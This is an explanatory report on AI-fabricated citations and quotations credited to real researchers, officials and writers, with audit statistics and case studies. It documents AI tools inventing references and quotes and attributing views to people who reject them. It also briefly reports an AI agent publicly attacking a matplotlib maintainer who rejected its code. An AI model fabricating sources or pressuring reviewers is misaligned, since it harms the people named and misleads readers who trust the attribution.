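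In *Fabricated citations*, a letter to *The Lancet* separate from the test of 26 models, Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026) audited almost 2.5 million open-access papers published in PubMed Central between January 2023 and February 2026. They checked only the 97.1 million references with a PubMed identifier, which is the number of a record in the main index of biomedical literature. Software compared each reference with the record under its number. After filtering out formatting differences, partly with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers searched four databases for the titles that still did not match, and classed a reference as fabricated if none of the databases contained it.

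They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023 about one paper in 2,828 had at least one. By 2025 the share had grown to one in 458, and among papers from the opening seven weeks of 2026 it was one in 277. Their letter also gives a rate of 56.9 per 10,000 papers for early 2026. One in 277 is only 36 per 10,000, so the higher rate presumably counts references rather than papers, since one paper can contain several.

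*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) compares the designs of the two studies, whose results differ by a factor of about twenty. For the last quarter of 2025, Topaz and colleagues report 51.3 invented references per 10,000 papers. With about 39 checked references per paper, that is one reference in 7,700. Zhao and colleagues put the rate in the same collection at one in 370.

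The identifiers probably explain most of this. An article that does not exist has no PubMed number of its own, so the audit includes an invented reference only if a person or a program has given it another article's number. The audit excluded the 23% of references without a number. Topaz and colleagues describe these as mostly websites, books and other unindexed material, but most invented articles would be among them too.

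A blind check of 500 entries confirmed 91% of the references that the system had classed as fabricated, so a few hundred of the 4,046 may be real works or ordinary errors. The researchers did not measure how many fabrications the system missed. Practical Neurology reported that they also could not determine the cause, which might be a chatbot, deliberate misconduct or a paper mill (a business that sells authorship of papers, many of them fake). The growth is better evidence than the total because the same method, with the same weaknesses, produced every year's figure.

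### A sample from five publishers

Naddaf and Quill report an estimate that Nature's news team made with Grounded AI, which sells reference-checking software. The company drew a random sample of more than 4,000 publications from 2025, with equal numbers each month from Elsevier, Sage, Springer Nature, Taylor & Francis and Wiley. It ranked the publications by how many serious citation errors they had and how closely those errors resembled the ones in 20,000 papers it had generated with two AI models.

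Journalists checked the 100 most suspicious publications by hand. In 65 they confirmed at least one reference to a work that did not seem to exist. Another 22 turned out to cite genuine works, and 13 were unclear, some because they cited regional journals in languages other than English. Scaling up the confirmed cases gives

65 / 4,000 × 7,000,000 ≈ 114,000

which is the basis for the report that more than 110,000 of the year's roughly seven million scholarly publications contain invalid references. Sampling error alone allows anything from about 86,000 to 142,000. If all 13 unclear cases were also invalid, the central figure would be about 137,000.

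The true number is probably higher. The software rated a few hundred more publications as having some risk of hallucinated citations, but nobody checked those by hand. Large publishers also have more resources for screening references than small ones. This estimate and the similar figure of 146,932 from Zhao and colleagues don't confirm each other, because this one counts publications and theirs counts references in a different body of literature.

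### Audits of conference papers

Computer science conferences review and publish papers much as journals do in other fields. GPTZero, the detection company that supplied Ansari's sample, scanned the papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, and accounts of the result disagree. Goldman (2026), in *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, writes of "hundreds" of hallucinated citations but has "100+" in the headline. GPTZero's public list, which outsiders can check, has 100. Ansari counts 53 papers in the list and notes that the company's page gives 51 in one place. The 53 papers are 1.1% of the 4,841 that GPTZero scanned and 1.0% of the 5,290 accepted, so both percentages circulate.

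The NeurIPS board replied that a wrong reference does not necessarily invalidate a paper, and that an author may just have asked a model to format a partial citation. GPTZero told Goldman that its tool is more than 99% accurate, but the tool caught only about 72% of known fakes in the test by Shi and colleagues. GPTZero's staff remove false alarms by checking manually, but these checks do not recover fakes the software missed.

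*Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) reports far more at the same conference, with at least two likely hallucinated references in roughly one in twenty NeurIPS 2025 papers. The researchers' program, RefChecker, looks for references to works that do not exist and references to real works with a badly wrong author list. It ignores differences in year or venue.

False alarms could account for part of the difference. Badalova and Mayr tested RefChecker and four similar tools on 104 references they had verified by hand. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 problematic references but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound ones. The other tools wrongly flagged between 20 and 53. At RefChecker's error rates, checking 1,000 references that included ten fakes would produce about ten correct warnings and 500 false ones. Russinovich and colleagues used a narrower definition of an error and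 searched the web again for unresolved cases, so their rate of false alarms should be much lower. Still, their figure is less reliable than one based on checking every flag by hand.

*The 17% Gap* is an example of what can happen without such checks. İlter (2026), in *The 17% Gap*, examined 5,514 citations in 50 surveys of AI research and could not trace 17.0% of them. But İlter attributes 78.5% of these "phantoms" to software that garbled the text when extracting it from PDFs, and only 5.1% to pure invention. That is 48 references, or 0.9% of the total. The paper now has the title *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*

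Xu and colleagues used software to look up 2.2 million citations from 56,381 papers at eight AI and security conferences, and it flagged 2,530. A team of 16 then spent about a month checking the flagged citations and confirmed that 739 were invalid. Of these, 603 were untraceable and the rest had seriously wrong details. The share of papers with an invalid citation averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and rose to 1.61% in 2025, so more than half of the 2025 rate might have occurred without any recent change in how people use AI.

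*The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo, 2026) found no untraceable citations in the 2021 proceedings of four conferences on high-performance computing, but 38 in the 2025 proceedings, spread over 13 of 353 papers. The 38 include reworded titles of real papers. All four conferences required authors to disclose their use of AI, but none of the papers acknowledged using it to generate citations.

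In computational linguistics, *HalluCitation Matters* reports at least one fake reference in 20 papers from 2024 and in 275 from 2025, or 2.59% of the 2025 papers at three conferences. These counts are minimums because the study mainly checked references that mentioned arXiv or the field's own conferences. It also stopped checking a paper after finding one fake, so it gives no total for fake references. In 2026, according to Badalova and Mayr, final checks at ACL, one of those conferences, found citations of nonexistent literature in more than 100 accepted papers.

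The smallest count comes from computing education, where *Testing Our Foundations* identifies 30 hallucinated references in 14 papers, out of 113,588 references published since 2021. At the field's main conference, the Technical Symposium, the number rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. The total is low partly because the definition is strict and partly because the researchers could not link 73,968 references to a publication record and examined only the 904 attributed to venues in their own field. They would have missed an invented psychology article, for example.

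The next table gives each of these results as the share of papers with at least one invented reference. The last column shows whether the count includes references that pair a real title with false authors.

| Papers | Share affected | Includes false authors on a real title? |
|---|---|---|
| Open-access biomedical papers, early 2026 | 0.4% | No |
| Five large publishers, 2025 | 1.6% | No |
| NeurIPS 2025, GPTZero's list | 1.1% | Yes |
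| NeurIPS 2025, RefChecker | about 5%, with two or more | Yes, if the list is badly wrong |
| Eight AI and security conferences, 2025 | 1.6% | No |
| Three computational-linguistics conferences, 2025 | 2.6% | No |
| Four high-performance computing conferences, 2025 | 3.7% | No, counted separately |
| Computing-education Technical Symposium, 2026 | 2.3% | Yes |

### Whose names appear

The last column matters most for the person named. In *Testing Our Foundations*, 13 of the 30 references were completely invented. The other 17 had the title of a real paper and at least one made-up or wrong author, so a search by title would not have caught any of them. One of the 17 credited David Weintrop, Shriram Krishnamurthi and Armando Fox, all prominent in computing education, with a 2023 paper on AI code generation that other people wrote.

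Bienz and colleagues counted 46 references in which most of the listed authors were wrong, and again found none in 2021. They treated every author of a wholly invented work as wrong, so the 46 include some of the 38 untraceable references.

Maxim Topaz, who led the biomedical audit, says in CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find* that an AI tool sometimes cites a real author for invented research and sometimes makes up the whole citation. Zhao and colleagues used the arXiv papers to measure how the names in hallucinated references differ from those in real ones. They paired each unmatched reference with a real one from a paper of the same month and subfield whose reference list was the same length and had no unmatched entries.

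Authors in hallucinated references were 22.2% less likely than those in real references to match a real researcher's profile. Those who did were more prominent than authors in real references, with 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations. They were also 6.4 percentage points more likely to have a male name. Zhao and colleagues report this as a relative increase of 7.6%, which implies that about 91% of names in hallucinated references were male, compared with about 84% in the comparison group. The people who publish these references tend to be less established. Last authors on arXiv papers with hallucinated references had 62.1% fewer earlier publications than those on comparable papers.

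A preference for prominent names fits the way a model composes a reference when an author asks for a source on a topic and leaves the model to choose the name. This is compatible with the finding by Fan and colleagues that models guess most readily about obscure works, because their questions specified the work. Little-known researchers may therefore be at greater risk when someone asks about them directly, and famous ones when the request names nobody.

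These results depend on distinguishing between researchers who share a name. Zhao and colleagues kept only authors with a full first and last name, removed middle names, and collected every paper under each name in Semantic Scholar. They then used a model that places papers on similar subjects close together, and kept only the papers within a set distance of the paper containing the reference. They counted a cited author as real if at least one paper remained. The main differences persisted when they slightly tightened or loosened the distance limit.

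The filter separates a chemist from a computer scientist of the same name, but it merges the papers of two computer scientists who share a name and work on similar problems into one profile, which then looks unusually productive. If models favour common names, this would exaggerate the prominence of the people they credit. An invented name that happens to match someone in the field also counts as a real person. Including these accidental matches is a flaw if the aim is to measure how often models refer to real researchers, but readers may well assume that the reference is to that person's work.

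The filter also makes the comparison uneven. A real reference's author has at least one relevant paper, the cited one, so even a newcomer will usually pass. Someone credited with an invented work passes only if they have written something else on a similar subject. The filter therefore tends to drop real researchers with few publications from the hallucinated group, which could explain part of the 68.8% difference and part of the 22.2%. Changing the distance limit does not remove the problem.

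Zhao and colleagues made another comparison that avoids this problem. In papers containing hallucinated references, the genuine references also tended to have more productive and more cited authors than the references in similar papers. Since both groups consist of real works, the filter affects them in the same way. The preference for prominent researchers therefore seems real, though its size is uncertain. The result for gender is weaker, because the researchers inferred gender from first names and assigned each name to the more probable gender. They call the evidence suggestive.

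Hallucinated references also list fewer authors than real ones. Many fields list a senior researcher last, but the last author in a hallucinated reference is the more established one less often than in real references, by 12 percentage points. Models seem to reproduce well-known names more reliably than the order in which real teams list them.

Excluding initials leaves out many people, because many citation styles use them. The analysis would omit a reference to "Nanda, N.", like the one in Ansari's sample. The results also come only from arXiv, so they may not hold for medicine or law. Zhao and colleagues compare groups and do not estimate how many people have had work falsely credited to them. Multiplying 146,932 references by a typical number of authors would not give that figure, because some names belong to nobody, some people appear repeatedly, and the total omits real papers cited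 with a false author.

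## Researchers and authors credited with work they did not write

Most people whose names appear on invented work probably never find out. The known cases come from people who noticed, complained and found an editor or reporter who would listen, so they over-represent well-known people and successful complaints. These cases are still the best evidence of how a false attribution harms the person named.

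### Invented papers and books

Charles Hodges and Stephanie Moore are education researchers who often work together. Early in 2026 an adjunct professor asked them for a copy of their 2023 paper "Instructional presence and learner success in synchronous and asynchronous eLearning", which he hoped to share with his students. The paper does not exist, according to the Inside Higher Ed story quoted in Information for Practice's *Journal submissions riddled with AI-created fake citations* (2026). The reference was convincing because it named the *Online Learning Journal*, where Moore has published, and the only sign that it was fake was a DOI that led to an error page. Briefly's *Journal Submissions Riddled With AI-Created Fake Citations*, which has more of the story, adds that Hodges was also asked to review a book proposal. Its list of competing titles included a nonexistent book that he and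 Moore had supposedly edited for Springer, with a year and a short summary. Because the fake paper came up in a private request and the fake book in an unpublished proposal, they had no obvious editor to ask for a correction.

Ivan Oransky co-founded Retraction Watch, a news site that covers retractions and research misconduct. On 13 November 2025 the *DARU Journal of Pharmaceutical Sciences* published a paper criticising websites where readers comment on published research, particularly PubPeer. Oransky is a volunteer board member of the foundation behind PubPeer. The paper credited him with a 2019 article in *Nature*, "A new kind of watchdog is shaking up research", which he did not write. For Better Science (2025) reproduces the reference, which has a volume, a page number and a DOI that leads nowhere.

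Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature flags paper with fabricated reference* (2025) reports that five of the flagged paper's 17 references do not seem to exist. The researchers credited with them include Elisabeth Bik, who investigates suspect research, and John Ioannidis of Stanford. The DOI given for the article attributed to Ioannidis belongs to a study of bone death in rabbits' hips.

Retraction Watch learned of the paper from a tip. Six days after publication, the journal added a note saying it would act after an investigation, but it corrected nothing. Mohammad Abdollahi, the journal's editor-in-chief and the paper's last author, told Retraction Watch that the two authors who edited the paper last had used ChatGPT to check the references for mistakes, which, if true, means the check introduced the errors.

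In July 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte finished a review of the computer system that Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations uses to penalise welfare recipients. The report attributed two nonexistent books to Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the University of Sydney: *The Rule of Law and Administrative Justice in the Welfare State* and *The Rule of Law and Administrative Discretion*. According to a journalist's enquiry that the department later released, Crawford had written blog posts with similar titles and a book called *The Rule of Law and the Australian Constitution*.

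Christopher Rudge, another academic at the university, read the report in early August. Graell (2025), in *Deloitte returns thousands of dollars to the Australian government*, describes him knocking on colleagues' doors to ask whether the titles were theirs. Rudge told the Associated Press, in a story carried by Newsday, that the first error he spotted was a book attributed to Crawford whose title seemed to be outside her field. According to aggregoctt's *Deloitte will refund Australian government for AI hallucination-filled report*, Crawford told the *Australian Financial Review* that the false credit concerned her and that she wanted Deloitte to explain where the citations came from.

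Deloitte explained the errors to the government in a letter of 2 September, which the Department of Finance has released. Staff had given ChatGPT and an in-house AI tool the full list of sources and the draft citations, and instructed the tools to complete the citations in a set style. Staff checked the results but missed some errors. On 26 September Deloitte delivered a corrected report. It dropped a dozen references to Crawford's two supposed works, according to RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025). By then the employment department had asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of its fee, A$97,587. The department complained that Deloitte had apologised for poorly transcribed citations without telling it that AI was the cause.

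The best-known case in the United States involves the Make America Healthy Again (MAHA) Commission, led by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. Its report on children's health, published on 22 May 2025, had more than 500 references. One reference listed the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes as first author of a paper in *JAMA Pediatrics* on teenagers' mental health and substance use during the pandemic. Keyes learned of the reference when a reporter contacted her for NOTUS's *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don’t Exist*. She had studied the subject but had published no such paper. McDuffie and Benadjaoud (2025) reported in *RFK Jr.'s MAHA report contained nonexistent studies* that the journal had confirmed the paper did not exist. Keyes told them she would gladly send the commission a correction but didn't know where to send it, because no one had told her.

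NOTUS published its story on 29 May, and by the next day the commission had replaced the reference. Tuquero (2025) compared the two versions in *How fake citations appeared in RFK Jr.’s MAHA report*. The original report said that 20–25% of adolescents had symptoms of anxiety. The replacement source, a report from the health-policy organisation KFF, put the figure at 21%, so the claim was roughly right even though the paper first cited for it did not exist.

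The White House blamed "formatting issues" and did not say whether anyone had used AI. Some of the report's links contained "oaicite", a piece of text that users have seen in ChatGPT's output. This is good evidence that some of the references came from ChatGPT, but it does not show that the one naming Keyes did.

### An investigation by the person named

"Global Business Strategies in the Digital Age" appeared in the *Global International Journal of Innovative Research* in December 2023, credited to Diomidis Spinellis, a professor of software engineering in Athens. Spinellis found out when a colleague who had seen the title on Google Scholar asked him to summarise the article for an MBA newsletter. The article claimed to have empirical evidence but presented none, and its text never cited the works in its reference list.

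Spinellis then downloaded all 220 of the journal's articles. He suspected that a lack of citations in the text was a sign of AI writing, so he used a script to count the brackets that usually enclose them. He read the 53 articles with the fewest brackets and the ten with the most. He also ran five articles from each group through Turnitin, a service that estimates how much of a text is AI-generated.

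| Articles | Number read | Probably mostly AI-generated | Turnitin scores for five of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest citations in the text | 53 | At least 48 | 82% to 100% |
| Most citations in the text | 10 | None | All below 20% |

The two groups differ clearly, but they are the extremes of the ranking. Spinellis did not read the 157 articles in between, so his results do not show how much of the journal was AI-generated. He also acknowledges that his judgements were subjective and that Turnitin's method is opaque.

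Many of the AI-generated articles seem to carry the names of people who wanted a publication for their CVs, so the number of people falsely named is not 48. Most of these authors' email addresses appeared to work. One author who replied to Spinellis suggested that the editors publish ready-made articles and then invite researchers to put their names on them.

The journal stopped publishing articles falsely credited to professors at well-known universities after its first 52 articles. Dominy calls false authorship the journal's predominant category, but if Spinellis's dates are right, it accounts for less than a quarter of the 220 articles.

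Spinellis needed only two prompts, totalling 67 words, to get ChatGPT to write a 1,900-word article, about as long as the one falsely published under his name.

To get the article under his name removed, Spinellis discussed it on X, asked about it on a forum for academics and wrote to the journal's other authors. Within days the journal's whole site went offline, including its genuine articles. When it returned, only the article under his name was missing. The ones credited to the two dead professors, Christodoulos Floudas and Georges Guiochon, were still there.

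### Later reports of fake journals

Similar journals have since used the names of much more famous people. NBC News' *Academic journals publishing fake AI generated stories* (2026) describes a network that published more than a hundred AI-generated papers within a few months. Vasant Dhar, a professor of data science at New York University, learned of one in late March 2026, when a colleague asked about an odd new article under his name. The article was also listed on his Google Scholar profile.

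The paper credited to the cardiologist Eric Topol named six authors. Five said they had never seen it, and reporters could not find anyone matching the sixth, according to Retraction Watch's *Journal goes dark after impersonating Eric Topol and others*. One of the five, Michael Matheny of Vanderbilt University, learned of the paper from a colleague and alerted the others. The paper got his middle initial wrong, along with the first initials of several other authors. After Topol posted on X, the publisher's website was gone by the evening.

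Complaints do not always work so well. Alan Said, a computer scientist at the University of Gothenburg, received a Google Scholar alert about a new paper on AI and sustainable development that was published under his name but that he had not written. He complained to the company that had registered the journal's web address, which replied that the article had been deleted. The paper was still online under someone else's name, and two days later it had a third author. Times Higher Education broke the story in November 2026, and the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 retold it in *恶劣骗局！AI垃圾论文乱加大佬作者，Hinton、李飞飞、LeCun、吴恩达等中招* (2026).

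Said then found two sister journals with the same editors. One had published dozens of papers under the names of well-known academics, including Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. Said's name was removed, but someone else was falsely credited in his place.

It is not always clear whether AI wrote a misattributed article. The psychologist Maryam Farhang found an unfamiliar paper on autism on her Google Scholar profile. The paper was published in May 2025 in the *Journal of Research in Allied Life Sciences*. Two of its references still contained placeholders such as "insert pages", which a chatbot or a careless person could have left. In January 2026 the journal told her that it had used her name by mistake. It took the article down without retracting it, according to Retraction Watch's *Researcher ‘honestly shocked’ to discover name on paper, editor claims misunderstanding*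 (2026). Copies remained on ResearchGate, a networking site for researchers, and on the website of the university that publishes the journal.

### Books for sale under a writer's name

Fake books appeared on Amazon under the name of Jane Friedman, who writes about the publishing industry and advises authors. They had titles such as *How to Write and Publish an eBook Quickly and Make Money*, and Friedman (2023) lists five of them. She had often asked ChatGPT what Jane Friedman would say about a subject, and the books' opening pages read to her like its answers. The resemblance supports an informed guess that AI wrote the books but doesn't prove it.

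When she complained, Amazon asked for her trademark registration numbers. She had none, so Amazon closed the case and said the books would stay on sale. Some of the titles had also been added to her official profile on Goodreads, a book-review site owned by Amazon. To correct the profile, she would have had to join a group and post a request to volunteer "librarians".

Friedman published her account on 7 August 2023. Goodreads cleaned up her profile within hours, and by the next morning the books seemed to be gone from both sites. She attributed this largely to her standing in the industry and asked what writers with smaller profiles would do. She later said in Bloomberg Law's *Fake Books on Amazon Drive Authors to Shield Their Names From AI* that she was working with a lawyer to trademark her name.

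The next table compares how long it took to discover and correct five of the false attributions.

| Person named | From publication to discovery | From discovery or complaint to correction |
|---|---|---|
| Oransky | Less than a week | Editor's note within a week of publication, but no correction |
| Keyes | About a week | A few days at most |
| Topol | About three and a half weeks | Hours |
| Crawford | About a month | Five weeks after a journalist's enquiry |
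| Spinellis | About nine months | Days after he went public |

The quickest corrections followed press coverage or a complaint from someone with a large audience, and most errors get neither. Maxim Topaz told CBS News that none of the fabricated references in his biomedical audit had been corrected or retracted.

### What the named person loses

The best-documented harm is lost time. Farhang contacted the journal, met one of its editors, informed her university, posted a warning on LinkedIn and asked ResearchGate to remove its copy. Another author told Friedman that she had reported 29 illegitimate books in one week. Nobody has measured how many hours people spend on this work, which falls to the person named because nobody else has as much reason to do it.

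False entries in publication records are also well documented. Dhar's and Farhang's Google Scholar profiles each listed an article they did not write, and Goodreads listed books under Friedman's name that she did not write. Readers tend to assume that people control their own profiles. According to Dominy, the article under Spinellis's name had been cited three times by the time Spinellis investigated, so other papers now credit him with its contents. Spinellis adds that if a journal retracts a fake article, the retraction is recorded against the person falsely named as its author. None of the people described here has reported such a retraction.

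A false attribution can also credit someone with views they do not hold. The MAHA report claimed that 25% to 40% of mild asthma cases were overprescribed, and cited a nonexistent paper by Harold Farber, a specialist in children's lung diseases. Farber told NOTUS even his real research would not support that claim. His research covered one Medicaid programme in Texas, using data from 2011 to 2015, and he called applying the results to the whole country in 2025 "a tremendous leap of faith". The revised report dropped the figures.

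A real paper can be misused in the same way. Deloitte's report cited an article by the legal scholar Terry Carney under the wrong title and used it to support a recommendation about software design. The article actually argues against imposing excessive conditions on people who receive benefits, according to the enquiry released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations. After the mathematician Matthew Rudd and his colleagues published a malaria study, a letter to the journal, apparently written with AI, cited papers as refutations of it. One of Rudd's co-authors had written those papers, and they did not refute the study, he says in Briefly's *AI likely driving surge in letters to the editor*.

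These misstatements are on record. Whether they changed anyone's opinion of Farber or Carney is unknown.

Suspicion of misconduct is a more serious risk. The one clear example is Zarnie Khadjesari, a health scientist at the University of East Anglia, who was one of the two scientists falsely listed as editors of the paper under Topol's name. When the fraud came to light, she was publicly accused of being part of it, and the accusation reached Topol's followers. She defended herself on social media and told Dominy the experience was "exhausting and emotional".

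Colleagues may believe that someone credited with a whole article wrote it. If the text is poor and obviously AI-generated, its supposed author looks incompetent or dishonest. Spinellis thinks that his record protected him and that a young academic applying to a department where nobody knows their work might be less lucky. This is a plausible inference, since an applicant may never learn why a committee turned them down. However, none of the people in these cases reported losing a job or a grant.

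Suspicion over an invented citation usually falls on the person who cited it rather than the people it names. Sweden's national committee on research misconduct dismissed a complaint against Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI, which alleged that her book contained hallucinated references, according to Retraction Watch's *Misconduct case dropped against AI expert after claims of AI use* (2026).

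False attribution can also take credit from the people who did the work. This is clearest when a reference attaches the wrong names to a real paper. One reference credited three prominent computing-education researchers with other people's study of AI code generation. When the paper is invented, the person named may be the one who loses credit. Farber had done research on asthma prescriptions, and Crawford had written a book on the rule of law, but the references pointed to works that do not exist. The effect of the missing credit on anyone's career is hard to see, and nobody seems to have tried to measure it.

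### Does a flattering citation harm anyone?

Many of these false attributions are flattering. Hodges and Moore were credited with a paper that a stranger wanted to teach, and Oransky with an article in *Nature*. Academics generally want to be cited, and the people named in hallucinated references tend to be prominent already, so it is fair to ask how the false credit harms them.

False credit arguably brings researchers little real benefit. A citation to a nonexistent paper does not raise the citation count of a real one. If a database creates an entry for the invented paper, an honest researcher has to disown it, and a researcher who knowingly keeps it on a CV is claiming work they did not do. Hodges and Moore gained nothing from the professor's interest and had to tell him that there was no paper to send.

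The person named also has no say in what the invented work claims. If a government report cites an invented paper attributed to a lung specialist, it may do so to support a claim the specialist disagrees with. The risk is greater on contested subjects, where a title alone can imply a position. In May 2026 the editors of the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* published an editorial about attacks on academic freedom. At least nine of its 31 references were faulty, and some credited real scholars with articles they had not written, according to Retraction Watch's *Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references*.

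False credit arguably also wrongs a person even if they lose nothing by it. Farhang told Retraction Watch that "authorship comes with responsibility". An author vouches for a work and answers for its mistakes, and nobody can commit someone else to that duty without asking. This argument is strongest for whole articles and books, where the person named appears to be making the claims directly, and weaker for a reference in somebody else's paper.

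An invented reference probably does no harm to the person named if it sits in a long list, is cited for an unremarkable claim and is never looked up. That may describe most of the invented references now in print. Their main victims are readers, who think a claim has support that it lacks. But nobody can tell in advance which reference a student, a journalist or a hiring committee will look up, and the person named cannot object to a reference they have never heard of.

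Some editors have started to tell researchers when a fabricated citation names them. On 31 March 2026, the editor-in-chief of *Disability Studies Quarterly* emailed the scholar Sarah Richardson about a hallucinated citation involving her work, according to Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026). Richardson had seen invented citations in her students' work but was surprised to find herself named in one.

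## Invented quotations and court opinions

Anyone who doubts a citation can search for the title, but nobody keeps a record of everything a person has said in speeches, interviews and podcasts, so failing to find a quotation's exact words proves little. Even the supposed speaker may be unsure whether they said them. Lee McIntyre, a research fellow at Boston University, could only answer that he had never "to my knowledge" used a phrase credited to him, according to The New York Times' *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up*.

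An editor can check a quotation more easily when the text names its source, because the editor can search that blog post or book for the words. In several of the cases below, the text named a source and the error was published anyway.

### The Ars Technica retraction

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a popular tool for drawing charts in the programming language Python. In February 2026 he rejected a code change from an account called MJ Rathbun, which he identified as an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision. A post on the account's website then accused him of "gatekeeping". 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* points out that outsiders could not tell whether an agent had written the post by itself or a person was behind it. Shambaugh described the episode on his blog, and on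 13 February the technology site Ars Technica published an article about it by Benj Edwards and Kyle Orland.

Explaining later where the article's quotations came from, Edwards said he was working from bed with a fever and tried an experimental tool, built on Anthropic's Claude Code, that was supposed to extract verbatim passages, according to Harrison Dupré in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*. The tool would not process Shambaugh's post because its discussion of harassment conflicted with the tool's content policy. Edwards then pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why. TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* (2026) reports that he mistook the resulting paraphrase for Shambaugh's own wording and did not compare it with the original.

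One of the printed quotations had Shambaugh predicting that "the boundary between human intent and machine output will grow harder to trace", a sentence he never wrote. According to OSnews, he pointed out the fakes in a comment under the article, and Ars Technica took the article down. A notice from the site, reproduced in MediaPost's *AI Goes Awry* (2026), puts publication at 2:40 pm and removal at 4:22 pm the same day. (TheWrap dates the removal two days later, which is when the editor's note appeared.) The editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, apologised to Shambaugh and to readers. Edwards, who said Orland had no part in the error, had lost his job by the end of the month.

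Shambaugh at first guessed that the invented quotations had something to do with his blog blocking AI agents from reading it. If Edwards's account is right, though, ChatGPT had the real words and still produced a paraphrase.

A text search would have caught the error. The article credited its quotations to a public blog post, so anyone could have searched the post for a few words from each and found that they were missing. Edwards could have done this when he moved the passages into his draft, or an editor could have done it before publication. Asking Shambaugh would also have worked, but he says, in a passage quoted by Techdirt, that Ars Technica had not contacted him. The site's ban on unlabelled AI material could not have prevented the error, because Edwards thought he was using Shambaugh's words.

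### A book and a newsletter

Five days after Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth* went on sale, New York Times reporter Benjamin Mullin asked him about a quotation from an unnamed researcher at DARPA, the US military's research agency. Two days later, the Times reported more than half a dozen invented or misattributed quotations in the sections it had reviewed.

| Person quoted | What the book printed | What was wrong |
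|---|---|---|
| Kara Swisher, technology journalist | A passage comparing a language model to a mirror | She never said it |
| Lisa Feldman Barrett, psychologist | Two remarks credited to her book *How Emotions Are Made* | Neither is in the book, and she disagrees with both |
| Meredith Broussard, New York University professor | A remark credited to her book *Artificial Unintelligence* | She said it in a 2023 radio interview |
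| Lee McIntyre | A two-part remark about efforts to undermine truth | The first part is genuine, but he does not recognise the second |

Swisher complained that the passage made her sound as if she had "a stick up my butt". Barrett's objection was more serious, because a reader who trusted the quotations attributed to her would misunderstand her theory. The book quotes her as writing that emotions "aren't just reactions to truth" and that young people integrate "emotional and social signals". She told the paper that emotions are not reactions at all, and that signals are neither emotional nor social until the brain gives them that meaning. McIntyre said that the ideas matched his work and that he would have accepted the disputed words without the quotation marks.

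Checking a quotation against only its named source can mislead. Broussard made the remark on the radio, so someone who searched only the book named as the source would wrongly conclude that it was invented.

Rosenbaum blames AI tools for rewriting some quotations while he and his editors were revising the text. If so, a quotation that was accurate in an early draft could be wrong in the printed book, so someone has to check the wording against the source after the last AI edit. For the new edition, he corrected Swisher's quotation and confirmed the wording with her by text message.

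A similar case came to light in the Netherlands two months earlier. Peter Vandermeersch, a former editor-in-chief of the newspaper NRC, was writing a newsletter as a fellow at the publisher Mediahuis. NRC found fake quotations in 15 of the 53 pieces he had written since October 2025, and Mediahuis suspended him, according to DutchNews' *Former NRC editor suspended for using AI quotes which are fake* (2026). *Senior European journalist suspended for publishing AI-generated quotes* (Desmarais, 2026) reports "dozens" of fake quotations.

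One piece about a special issue of the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) on the future of journalism included invented quotations from eight people. Menno van den Bos, a Dutch freelancer, spotted them and alerted the magazine. CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026) is a first-person account by one of the eight, who co-hosts a podcast connected with the issue. The podcaster spent "many minutes" trying to find where they might have made the remark about "immersive knowledge" attributed to them. Google's AI summary suggested a speech, but the speech was someone else's and quoted the podcaster on a different subject.

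Vandermeersch admitted that he had relied on AI summaries of reports and had quoted people where he should have paraphrased them. The podcaster replies that there was nothing to paraphrase, because the words did not exist. Removing the quotation marks would have satisfied McIntyre, whose views the book reported fairly. It would not have helped Barrett, because the book would still have credited her with a theory she rejects, or the podcaster, who had made no such remark.

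### Politicians in the news

Invented quotations attributed to public officials can mislead readers about what a government or party thinks. In 2024 the *Cody Enterprise*, a local newspaper in Wyoming, printed two stories with false quotations from the state's governor, Mark Gordon. The quotation in one story, about a workplace-safety rule, was entirely fabricated. The other story was about a new head of the state's wildlife department. For that one, the reporter seems to have combined an invented passage with a genuine one from a news release, according to the governor's spokesperson in *Reporter caught using artificial intelligence to create fake stories and quotes* (Hanson, 2024).

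The reporter, Aaron Pelczar, was new to journalism and had been at the paper for two months. CJ Baker of the rival *Powell Tribune* became suspicious when quotations from officials sounded like they came from a news release, but no release had been issued. The governor's staff knew nothing about the quotations until Baker called them. One of Pelczar's stories, about a parade, ended with an explanation of how to structure a news article. Before he resigned, Pelczar admitted using AI, according to Baker.

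The paper's editor, Chris Bacon, reviewed Pelczar's work and found seven stories with AI-generated quotations from six people. Baker counted seven people who said Pelczar had quoted them without speaking to them. Some of the people quoted told Bacon that the words sounded like something they would say. Plausible quotations may spare people embarrassment, but they are also harder to recognize as fabricated.

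Larger newspapers have made the same mistake. On 14 April 2026 The New York Times quoted Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservative Party, as calling politicians who had left his party "turncoats" and demanding that they resign their seats. The paper said he made the remark in a March speech. According to the correction reproduced by Willison (2026), an AI tool had summarised his views and presented the summary as a quotation. Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre* notes that the quotation also ran in print, on page A7.

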